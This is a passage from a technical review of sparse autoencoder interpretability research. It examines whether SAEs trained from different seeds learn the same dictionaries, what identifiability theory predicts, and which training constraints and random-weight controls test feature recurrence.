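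In their small example, two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. The SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Giving each feature its own latent leaves no error. But suppose one latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder direction (½, ½), and the other never activates. The active latent responds equally to both features, so the SAE always returns (½, ½), and its squared error over the two features adds up to 1. Small changes to the encoder or decoder cannot lower this error, because one latent can't get below 1 here and the other stays inactive until its response exceeds that of the active one.

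Tang and colleagues prove that a similar solution exists for every way an encoder can sort the features into groups, with one latent per group and at least two features in some group. There are 115,974 such groupings for ten perpendicular features, so training runs with different seeds could stop at many different solutions.

The proof shows only that changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower the loss, but real training changes both at once and may still lower it. The proof also replaces the true loss with one in which every feature appears by itself. If each of *n* features is present on at most a fraction *q* of inputs, the two losses differ by at most $n^2 q^2 C$, where *C* is the largest squared error on any input. With one feature per input on average, *q* is 1/*n* and the bound is *C*, which is too large to be a useful limit on the difference. SAEs for language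 models typically have dozens of latents active per token.

Tang and colleagues also found some evidence that training can reach poor solutions in practice. They trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In a second run, they reset the dead latents after 5,000 of the 30,000 steps. This run reached a lower loss, so the ordinary run had not found the best dictionary. They did not test whether resets also make runs with different seeds learn the same features.

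Tang and colleagues also report zero-error solutions in which no latent matches a true feature. This is not very surprising, because their loss has no sparsity penalty to rule out invertible mixtures of the right directions.

### A one-step encoder

Classical sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE applies one learned encoder to all of them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore describes an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones.

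*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the gap arises. Three features lie along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Sparse coding could therefore find the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly with two active latents. An SAE whose encoder rows equal its decoder directions returns (0.3, 0, 0) instead, and its reconstruction misses a quarter of the activation's squared length.

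No other encoder row solves the problem for all inputs. When the first two directions occur together, the first latent's activation should not depend on the strength of the second direction, so the latent's encoder row must be perpendicular to that direction. The same argument applies to the third direction, but in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be present at once, no encoder made of one matrix and a simple nonlinearity returns the correct code for every sparse input. This is true even when sparse coding could recover all the correct codes. The theorem covers every possible sparse combination, so the encoder could do better on a particular dataset.

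The limit on the encoder also affects the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. Sparse coding matched both the true codes and the true directions about 10% better than an SAE. An encoder with a hidden layer improved the match to the directions by a similar amount, but the match to the codes only slightly.

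The gap should matter more when many latents are active. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination, while sparse optimisation needs a number roughly proportional to it, up to a logarithmic factor. With 64 active latents, the square is 4,096, far above GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while the figure for sparse optimisation is 64 × ln(16,384/64), or about 355. These figures ignore constants, and an SAE's encoder is not purely linear, but they suggest that an SAE could fail to recover codes that are recoverable from GPT-2's activations.

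### Near-perfect reconstruction with the wrong dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well without learning the true dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 known features in 64 dimensions, using 20 seeds for each of ten combinations of penalty, width and share of nested features. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but no run recovered all the features at a cosine similarity of 0.95. The median feature's best match had an average cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.4 for random directions.

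The SAEs also failed when no features were nested, so nesting was not the cause. In theory, the best dictionary merges nested features, at least when there are only two, but none of the runs merged a pair. Training for twice as long hardly changed the result, and neither did training on small batches, the usual method, which Plascencia used for another 3,300 SAEs.

The learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. By these figures, about 75 to 123 latents were active on an average input, more than the 64 dimensions of the data. With that many active latents, the sparsity assumption fails, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data.

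Plascencia suggests that trained SAEs may not reach the best solution of the sparse coding problem. The encoder may be largely responsible. With about eight features present, measuring along one true feature's direction would pick up interference from the others with a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with feature strengths between 1 and 2. A one-step encoder could therefore reconstruct badly even with the correct dictionary, and an SAE may do better with the dense solution.

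In a test by Tang and colleagues on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered 84.9% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, while ReLU SAEs recovered none. The ReLU SAEs' average best match was 0.205, only slightly above the chance level of about 0.16. On GPT-2, however, ReLU latents recur more reliably across seeds than TopK latents. Either real activations differ from these artificial ones in some important way, or ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 learn similar latents across seeds without recovering the true features.

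### The same dictionary can give different codes

Nelson and colleagues use an explicit construction to prove that one dictionary can give different codes. In its simplest form, *k* = 2 and the dictionary contains four directions in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \frac{(1, \kappa)}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}}, \quad d_4 = \frac{(\kappa, 1)}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}},$$

with κ between 0 and 1. One encoder can use the first pair of directions and another the second pair. With κ = 0.5, the point (1, 1) has the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.745, 0.745). Both reconstruct it exactly with two active latents, but they have no active latent in common.

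This is an extreme case. The whole dictionary lies in a space of only *k* dimensions, so it could reconstruct only data close to that space. The theorem doesn't show that the codes of trained SAEs are ambiguous.

Nelson and colleagues therefore also compared the codes by matching the latents of two SAEs, then dividing the number of latents active in both codes by the number active in at least one. For TopK SAEs with *k* = 40 on Pythia-160M, the dictionaries had a mean cosine similarity of 0.813, but the codes had an overlap of only 0.398, which means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token.

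A condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, rules out ambiguous codes. A dictionary *D* has the restricted isometry property if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code *z*, with δ well below 1. The property keeps different sparse codes from producing almost the same activation. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, for example, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, but the activation it produces has a squared length of only 0.4. For just two directions, δ equals the absolute cosine between them.

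Checking the property for every set of latents is computationally infeasible. Nelson and colleagues instead require it only for sets that occur in practice, formed by taking the latents active on one input together with those active on another. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. To measure it on a set *S* of latents, they use

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2,$$

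where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines between the directions in *S*. This is the same as adding up each direction's squared cosines with all the others and averaging the sums. For speed, Nelson and colleagues take *S* to be the 2*k* latents with the strongest responses to one input.

For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected score is 79/768, or about 0.10. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so latents that respond to the same input overlap more than random directions do. However, the score is an average, while the property depends on the worst case.

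### A theorem with room for error

Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionary and codes are both nearly unique under four main conditions:

- Both SAEs have the approximate restricted isometry property.
- Every latent is the only one shared by some pair of observed active sets.
- The codes that use a given active set vary in all *k* directions.
- The reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, for a sufficiently small ε.

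The proof extends the idea of intersecting subspaces. Inputs that use one active set in the first SAE lie close to a *k*-dimensional subspace. Some active set in the second SAE must span nearly the same subspace. If two active sets in the first SAE share only one latent, their counterparts in the second SAE also share only one, and the two shared latents are partners. Their directions then satisfy

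$$\lVert d_i - s_i\,d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert \le \Bigl(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\Bigr)\frac{4\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\Bigl(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Bigr)^2},$$

where π gives the partner, $s_i$ is a sign, and ζ measures how varied the codes are. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both bounds shrink to zero with ε.

After their paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found that their original condition on varied codes was too weak. The inputs also have to share an active set in the second SAE, which the old condition did not ensure. They repaired the proof by adopting a stronger condition. Lean now verifies the main argument, but not the step that derives its assumptions from the new condition.

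Unlike the earlier theorem for noisy data, this one gives an explicit limit on the error, because it applies only if the right-hand side of the bound is at most ½√(1 − δ). For inputs of length one and *k* = 40, the error can be at most 1/(24√40), or about 0.7% of an input's length, even with the most favourable values, δ = 0 and ζ = 1. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to about 38% of the length, so real SAEs are far outside the theorem's range.

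The limit is much stricter than necessary, though. On artificial data, SAEs with an error of about 3% still learned almost identical dictionaries.

### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues used the theory to design what they call an identifiable SAE, with three changes to TopK:

1. Keep the *k* largest responses by absolute value, and let activations be negative. One latent can then represent both directions along a line.
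2. Add a penalty on *R*(*S*), which discourages overlap between latents that respond to the same input.
3. Replace the one-step encoder with five steps. Each step computes $z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\bigl(Sz^{(t-1)} + W(x-b)\bigr)$, starting from zero. Here *S* is a learned matrix that lets the latents correct one another, and AbsTopK applies the rule from the first change.

The experiments tested the changes cumulatively on SAEs with 4,096 latents. The artificial data had 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions, whose directions were either independent or clustered.

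| Data | SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active latents | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 |
| | + negative activations | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 |
| | + overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 |
| | + five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.149 | 0.633 |
| | + negative activations | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.804 |
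| | + overlap penalty | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.843 |
| | + five-step encoder | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| | + negative activations | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| | + overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| | + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On independent artificial data, the full model is almost perfectly stable. Negative activations account for most of the improvement in the dictionary, and the five-step encoder for most of the improvement in the codes. To confirm that the one-step encoder was the problem, Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries learned with negative activations and recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse coding algorithm. The overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

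On Pythia-160M, the full model reconstructs better than plain TopK, but its dictionaries and codes agree slightly less between seeds. The encoder does not seem to limit agreement there either. On the dictionaries learned with negative activations, matching pursuit gave less consistent codes than the SAE's own encoder (0.398 against 0.631). The overlap penalty lowered *R*(*S*) to 0.114, close to the level for random directions, but the dictionaries did not agree any better.

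Across the four SAE types on Pythia, those with lower error generally agreed less between seeds. The same was true on DINOv2, a vision model, where the full model had the lowest error and the lowest dictionary similarity (0.807, compared with 0.836 for TopK). These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on disagreement and does not apply at such high errors. However, they mean that reducing the error from its current level does not reliably make seeds agree.

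Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation, because the full model can reconstruct well but its runs still differ. They may be right, but the same result would occur if many dictionaries fitted Pythia's activations about equally well. A more flexible encoder could even increase the number of such dictionaries by making use of some that a one-step encoder can't handle.

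### What the theory explains about seeds

The theory gives good reasons not to expect full agreement, and it predicts some trends correctly. Raising *k* loosens the theorem's bound and makes the sets of active latents larger and harder to keep distinct. This fits the fall in stable latents as *k* rises in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Nearly dependent directions allow many similar reconstructions, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents concentrate in shared subspaces.

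The theory does not predict how much dictionaries trained from different seeds should differ, or which type of SAE should be most consistent across seeds on a real model. It also treats the dictionary as a whole, while in practice some latents recur in nearly every run and others in almost none. A theorem about single latents might be more useful. The proof by Nelson and colleagues already matches latents one at a time, so researchers could test whether stable latents meet its conditions more often than unstable ones, for example by overlapping less with the latents active alongside them.

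To help separate poor optimisation from a lack of uniqueness, researchers could also continue training two SAEs that started from different seeds for a long time, then compare their losses on the same held-out data. If the losses stayed equal while the dictionaries remained different, several dictionaries would probably fit about equally well. If one run kept a clearly lower loss, the other would have stopped at a worse solution.

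## Can training be changed so that dictionaries agree?

If several dictionaries fit a model's activations about equally well, an extra constraint on training can narrow the choice. Researchers have constrained the decoder, the encoder, the order of the latents and the training text, and have also combined SAEs from several seeds. One of these methods, the full version of the identifiable SAE, raised agreement on artificial data but not on Pythia-160M.

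Any training method meant to make dictionaries agree needs a baseline with the same *k* and training length, because these settings alone strongly affect stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents counted as stable at *k* = 64 after 1 billion training tokens, 56% at *k* = 128 and almost none at *k* = 256.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

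Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations. If the rows of *A* are activations, the dictionary is

$$D = WA,$$

where the entries of *W* are non-negative and each row sums to one. A relaxed version lets the directions deviate slightly from these averages.

The tests used vision models. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 after one-to-one matching. Agreement fell by a similar amount when 5% or 10% of the training data changed. With the constraint, agreement between seeds was about as high as for older methods such as matrix factorisation, and the relaxed version reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs. The 0.5 baseline may be unusually low, since Nelson and colleagues found a similarity of 0.836 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2.

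Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, attribute the agreement to a shared starting point from k-means, a clustering algorithm, rather than to the constraint. The geometry gives some support to this view. If the activations surround the origin, their weighted averages include short vectors in every direction, and the SAE can make up for a short vector with a larger feature activation. The constraint then limits a decoder vector's length but not its direction, so something else has to make the runs agree. Running k-means separately for each seed would test whether the shared starting point is responsible.

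The method may also not transfer easily to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung's own method requires the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to be one. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$, and the encoder row is

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i,$$

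which always meets the condition. In ordinary SAEs, this dot product falls into two groups, and latents with values near zero tend to have poor descriptions and no close counterpart in another dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports a similar split in the cosine between encoder and decoder.

On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with 65K latents and *k* = 20 agreed better across seeds with the constraint than without it, throughout training. Reconstruction generally improved too, and the method adds no settings to tune. In a test of removing spurious correlations from a classifier, however, standard training did slightly better on Gemma at an L0 of 110 or less.

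Part of the gain in agreement may come from fewer dead latents. About 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4K latents, but almost none were dead with the constraint. Dead latents lower the average cosine, so reviving them would raise it even if the other latents agreed no better than before.

The constraint also doesn't distinguish between many of the alternative dictionaries that arise in practice. In the earlier absorption example, both latents of the absorbed pair have a dot product of one, just as separate latents do. The same holds for either set of axes in the plane.

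### Putting the latents in order

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, give latents fixed positions and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, write the loss in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{P}} p(\ell)\,\Bigl\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} f_i(x)\,d_i \Bigr\rVert_2^2,$$

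where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of prefix lengths and *p*(ℓ) their weights. A Matryoshka SAE uses a handful of lengths, so latents within a group remain interchangeable. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE uses every length, which gives each latent its own place. HierarchicalTopK also uses nested reconstructions, but it ranks latents by activation separately for each input.

The example of *p* and *c* shows how ordering the latents can make dictionaries agree. Suppose that the two features occur as often as before, that both latents can be active at once and that activations can be negative. Any two directions that aren't parallel can then reconstruct every token exactly, so the ordinary loss is the same for all such pairs. However, the error from the first latent alone is lowest for the same mixture as in the hedging example, (2*p* + *c*)/√5. The nested loss is therefore lowest for only one dictionary,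 up to sign, with that mixture first and (*p* − 2*c*)/√5 second. Every run that reaches the optimum learns this dictionary, although both latents mix the two features. The two directions are the principal components of the data, which earlier work had shown that ordinary linear autoencoders also learn when their latents are ordered.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the optimal ordered SAE recovers the true dictionary exactly if sparse codes are unique and the features are sorted by frequency. The example contradicts this, because tilting the true dictionary's first latent towards *c* by a small amount ε lowers the one-latent error in proportion to ε but raises the full error only in proportion to ε². The proof appears not to cover this case because it varies only the last latent, which none of the shorter prefixes include.

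Ordering can still help in practice. Wang and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time, using ten seeds:

| SAE | Agreement between runs | Match to the true features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.031 |
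| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE did best on all three measures, but its low error surprised Wang and colleagues, since the extra constraint should make reconstruction harder. The other SAEs may have trained badly. In a second test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, TopK, Matryoshka and ordered SAEs all matched the true features at about 0.9 when the features were almost equally common, but the ordered SAE had a higher error.

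Ordered SAEs had mixed results on language models. For SAEs with 4,096 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the order of matched latents had a correlation of almost 0.8 between seeds. This matters less than the size of the correlation suggests, because matching already removes differences in order. Over the whole dictionary, the average cosine of matched latents was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs. Ordered SAEs did better than randomly grouped Matryoshka SAEs only among the early latents, and this advantage ended somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048. On Pythia-70M, it ended at about the first 128.

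The ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly less accurately on Gemma, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. Covering every prefix increases the compute needed for training.

### Combining several runs

Brzozowski and Chung describe another approach, mutual feature regularisation, in which Marks and colleagues train two SAEs with different seeds in parallel and penalise them for learning different latents. This doubles the training compute. Agreement within such a pair is weak evidence, because the two SAEs were trained to agree. A better test would be to train two pairs separately and compare one SAE from each.

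Ensembling keeps all the latents instead. Gadgil, Lin and Lee combine independently initialised SAEs by bagging, which pools separately trained models, or boosting, which trains each new model on the errors of earlier ones. An ensemble is less likely to miss a latent that only one seed finds, but simply joining *n* dictionaries multiplies both width and L0 by *n*.

Gerasimov and colleagues keep the width fixed by selecting latents:

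1. Train SAEs from several seeds and pool their decoder directions.
2. Go through the pool and drop any direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to one already kept.
3. Estimate how often each remaining direction reappears across the seeds.
4. Start a new SAE of the original width from the directions most likely to reappear, and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

On GPT-2, the resulting SAE had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and far fewer unstable latents. A modest number of seeds was enough for most of the selected latents to be stable. The choice of directions mattered, since an SAE built from those least likely to reappear did worse than a randomly initialised one trained for the same time.

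On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher on classification with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and on automatic descriptions (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on removing spurious correlations (0.258 against 0.269) and on targeted edits to a classifier's inputs (0.090 against 0.107).

Training all the source SAEs takes the most compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* suggests a way to select latents with less compute. Six statistics from a single run gave a stable latent a higher score than an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. However, selecting latents from one run can't recover stable latents that the run failed to learn.

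Pooling selects latents because they reappear across seeds, which guarantees some of the improvement in stability. Matching two pooled dictionaries built from separate sets of seeds would show how reproducible the whole procedure is. Pooling also keeps mistakes that every seed makes, such as a latent for words starting with S that never fires on "short", and discards latents that few seeds find, such as Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court latent.

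Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, copy latents directly from one run to the next. They train a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, score latents by their estimated effect on next-token loss, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score. The next run starts with the encoder rows of those latents frozen and everything else reset. After seven rounds of training, 197 of the dictionary's about 65,000 latents were kept in both of the last two selections.

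Later SAEs share those 197 encoder rows by construction. To check that the rows were useful, Martin-Linares and Ling froze 197 random rows in another SAE. Training drove the activity of the random latents towards zero, while the selected ones stayed in use. This shows that an SAE can make good use of the selected rows, but not that independent runs would find them. Freezing only the encoder rows leaves each latent's bias and decoder free to change, so latents with the same encoder row in two SAEs could fire on different tokens or contribute different directions.

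SAEs with the frozen latents did better on several SAEBench tests, including absorption, but at the lowest L0 levels their latents were much harder to describe.

### Changing the text or the error measure

FaithfulSAE, a 2025 method from Cho and colleagues, trains SAEs on text generated by the language model itself. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, this improves agreement between seeds, and the rationale is that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model. Another possible explanation is that generated text may be less varied than web text, so it would contain fewer rare patterns on which seeds could differ. It might also leave out features that the model needs to process text but seldom needs to generate it. Comparing SAEs trained on generated text with SAEs trained on equally varied outside text would help separate these explanations.

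The choice of training text affects agreement. When Wang and colleagues trained one SAE on the Pile and another on Dolma, two broad collections of text, agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than for two SAEs trained on the same collection.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead changed how the loss measures error. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little, so seeds may settle those directions differently. For a reconstruction error *r* and activation covariance Σ, they used

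$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r.$$

Setting α = 0 gives the usual squared error, and raising α gives those directions more weight. Higher values of α could reduce the share of unstable latents, but explained variance fell substantially.

### Methods aimed at splitting and absorption

Jin and colleagues designed C²R, or cross-sample consistency regularization, to remove the incentive for absorption. If $z_i$ lists latent *i*'s activations over a batch, and *j*(*i*) is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of *i*, the penalty is

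$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\bigl(0, \cos(d_i, d_{j(i)})\bigr)^2\,\bigl(\lVert z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\bigr).$$

In a batch of ten tokens from the absorption example, three have *p* alone and two have both features. Separate latents have perpendicular decoders, so their penalty is zero. The absorbed pair's decoders have a cosine of 0.71, and its activations have lengths √3 and 2 over the batch, which gives a penalty of 0.5 × 3.73 = 1.87. If weighted heavily enough, this penalty can exceed the reduction in sparsity loss from absorption.

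Jin and colleagues compared methods on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and *k* = 100. OrtSAE, one of the alternatives, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of activations. The output score measures how well the SAE preserves the language model's predictions, and 1 is the best value.

| SAE | Absorption | Output score | Mean cosine to most similar latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.333 |
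| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.187 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.104 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.099 |

C²R removes about two-thirds of the absorption without worsening the output score. Matryoshka removes more with a small loss in output score, but Chanin and colleagues found that it increases hedging. The number of latents per first letter, which measures splitting, was close to one for all four SAEs, so there was little room for improvement. The drop in cosine is partly a direct effect of the C²R penalty. Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may suppress genuine features with similar directions.

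Cao and colleagues change the architecture instead. Their Tree SAE arranges latents in layers and assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or none. A latent with a parent can fire only when the parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = f_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[f^*_{\text{parent}(i)}(x) > 0\bigr].$$

The loss requires the first layer to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two together, and so on. Training also periodically moves dead latents to parents that need more children.

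If "short" is a child of the S latent, the S latent must now be active on "short", but it could be only very weakly active, because any positive value opens the gate. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times of day and weekdays that is weakly active on political words, which gives it a spurious child for "Republican" and "Democrat".

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, and about as little as Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed better than both. Their main drawback is that they have more dead latents.

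No one has tested either method for agreement between seeds. Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs from different seeds, but only to measure how much the scores varied. Five runs can have equally low absorption with different latents. C²R might improve agreement by removing near-duplicates. Tree SAEs trained from different seeds could also differ in which latent is the parent of which, so a comparison would have to match the trees as well as the latents.

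### What does forced agreement prove?

Dictionaries can agree perfectly and still contain no information about the language model. In an extreme case, if a researcher drew one random dictionary, froze it as the decoder in every run and trained only the encoders, PW-MCC would be exactly 1.

Ordered SAEs show a milder version of this. When Wang and colleagues trained two from the same starting weights but on different text, the order of the latents matched almost perfectly and the average cosine similarity was 0.8. They suspect the later latents had barely moved from their starting weights, and a comparison with those weights supports this.

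Choosing one dictionary by convention can still be useful because it lets researchers reuse each other's labels. Wang and colleagues say that their loss "selects a canonical basis", but they warn that a wrong order could suppress equally valid alternatives. Several tests could help answer the separate question of whether the chosen dictionary is closer to the model's features.

Researchers know the true features in artificial data, so they can measure how well SAEs recover those features separately from how well SAEs agree with each other. In Wang and colleagues' test with 100 features, TopK SAEs agreed with each other better than Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups did, but matched the true features slightly less well. Artificial data should include correlated and nested features, since these can cause every run to learn the same wrong features.

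To test where agreement between dictionaries comes from on a language model, researchers can remove everything the runs share except the constraint itself, such as starting weights, k-means clusters or source SAEs. They can also apply the method to a model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share of ordinary TopK latents collapses on a randomly initialised GPT-2. If a new method kept agreement high on such a model, much of that agreement would probably come from the method.

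Comparing SAEs trained under different constraints would also be informative. If ordered, pooled and Archetypal SAEs all learned the same latent, no one method's constraint could explain it, but their shared preference for sparsity still could.

Interventions are the most direct test of a dictionary's choice of directions. In the example with *p* and *c*, the ordered dictionary reconstructs every token as well as the true one does. But if later layers use the two features for different purposes, removing the (2*p* + *c*)/√5 latent would disturb both uses, while removing a latent for *p* alone would disturb only the use of *p*.

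## Does recurrence show that a feature belongs to the model?

A constraint on training can make dictionaries agree regardless of what the language model contains. Ordinary runs have no such constraint, but they share a training text, a network architecture and an objective, any of which could produce the same latent in every run.

### How a latent can recur without the model using it

Suppose a sparse vector *z* lists which features a piece of text has, and the activations entering a layer are *Dz*. If the layer multiplies them by a matrix *W*, its output is

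$$W(Dz) = (WD)z.$$

The output has the same sparse code as the input, with the directions *WD* in place of *D*. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* to explain how a network with random weights could preserve structure in its input. If the dictionary *WD* meets the conditions of the uniqueness theorems and the autoencoders train successfully, they learn the same directions from every seed, even though *W* is untrained.

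The architecture can also add structure that isn't in the data. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when they contained sparse features. The SAE training objective can cause absorption, which can give every run a latent for words starting with S that never fires on "short".

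Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain how activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. A comment on the post describes data on a complicated curve in a plane and a layer that only rotates the plane. An SAE trained on the layer's output would still use separate latents for different parts of the curve.

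The difference probably matters in practice, because Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed much less when they only had to preserve the model's output. Some of the agreement between ordinary SAEs may therefore come from reconstructing parts of the activations that later layers hardly use.

### Random transformers

Researchers can train SAEs on a copy of a model with random weights to separate what the model has learned from what comes from its text and architecture. Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance in one version, and kept the trained token embeddings but randomised the rest in another. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent embedding.

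Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate that latent. In the larger models, scores were similar for random and trained weights, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. A good description evidently requires tokens to have consistent vectors, but doesn't require the model to have learned anything.

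Heap and colleagues found that the latents in trained and random models differed in how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not grow, which means that many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores. According to *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the result but thought the method of generating descriptions partly explained it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show whether SAEs find something more in trained models.

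Recurrence does better on this test. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same SAE settings on a trained GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents was much lower in the random model over a wide range of cosine thresholds, so the text, architecture and objective are not enough to produce most of the stable latents in the trained model.

The low share of stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights is the best evidence that recurrence has something to do with the model, but it describes the dictionary as a whole. Some individual latents, such as detectors for very common tokens, might still recur with random weights. The share could also be low because the dictionary is too narrow. If the random model's activations mainly encode which token is present, 16,384 latents are too few to give each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary its own latent, and each run may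 group the rarer tokens differently. Repeating the test with 65,536 latents would show whether the stable share stays low.

The model may not use a latent even if that latent depends on learned weights. Training makes many properties of the text easy to read from the activations, but later layers may not use some of them.

### Random dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained language model but restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted types of SAE, each with 73,728 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first had a frozen random decoder, and the second had a frozen random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

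| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description score (BatchTopK, L0 of 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Classification with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

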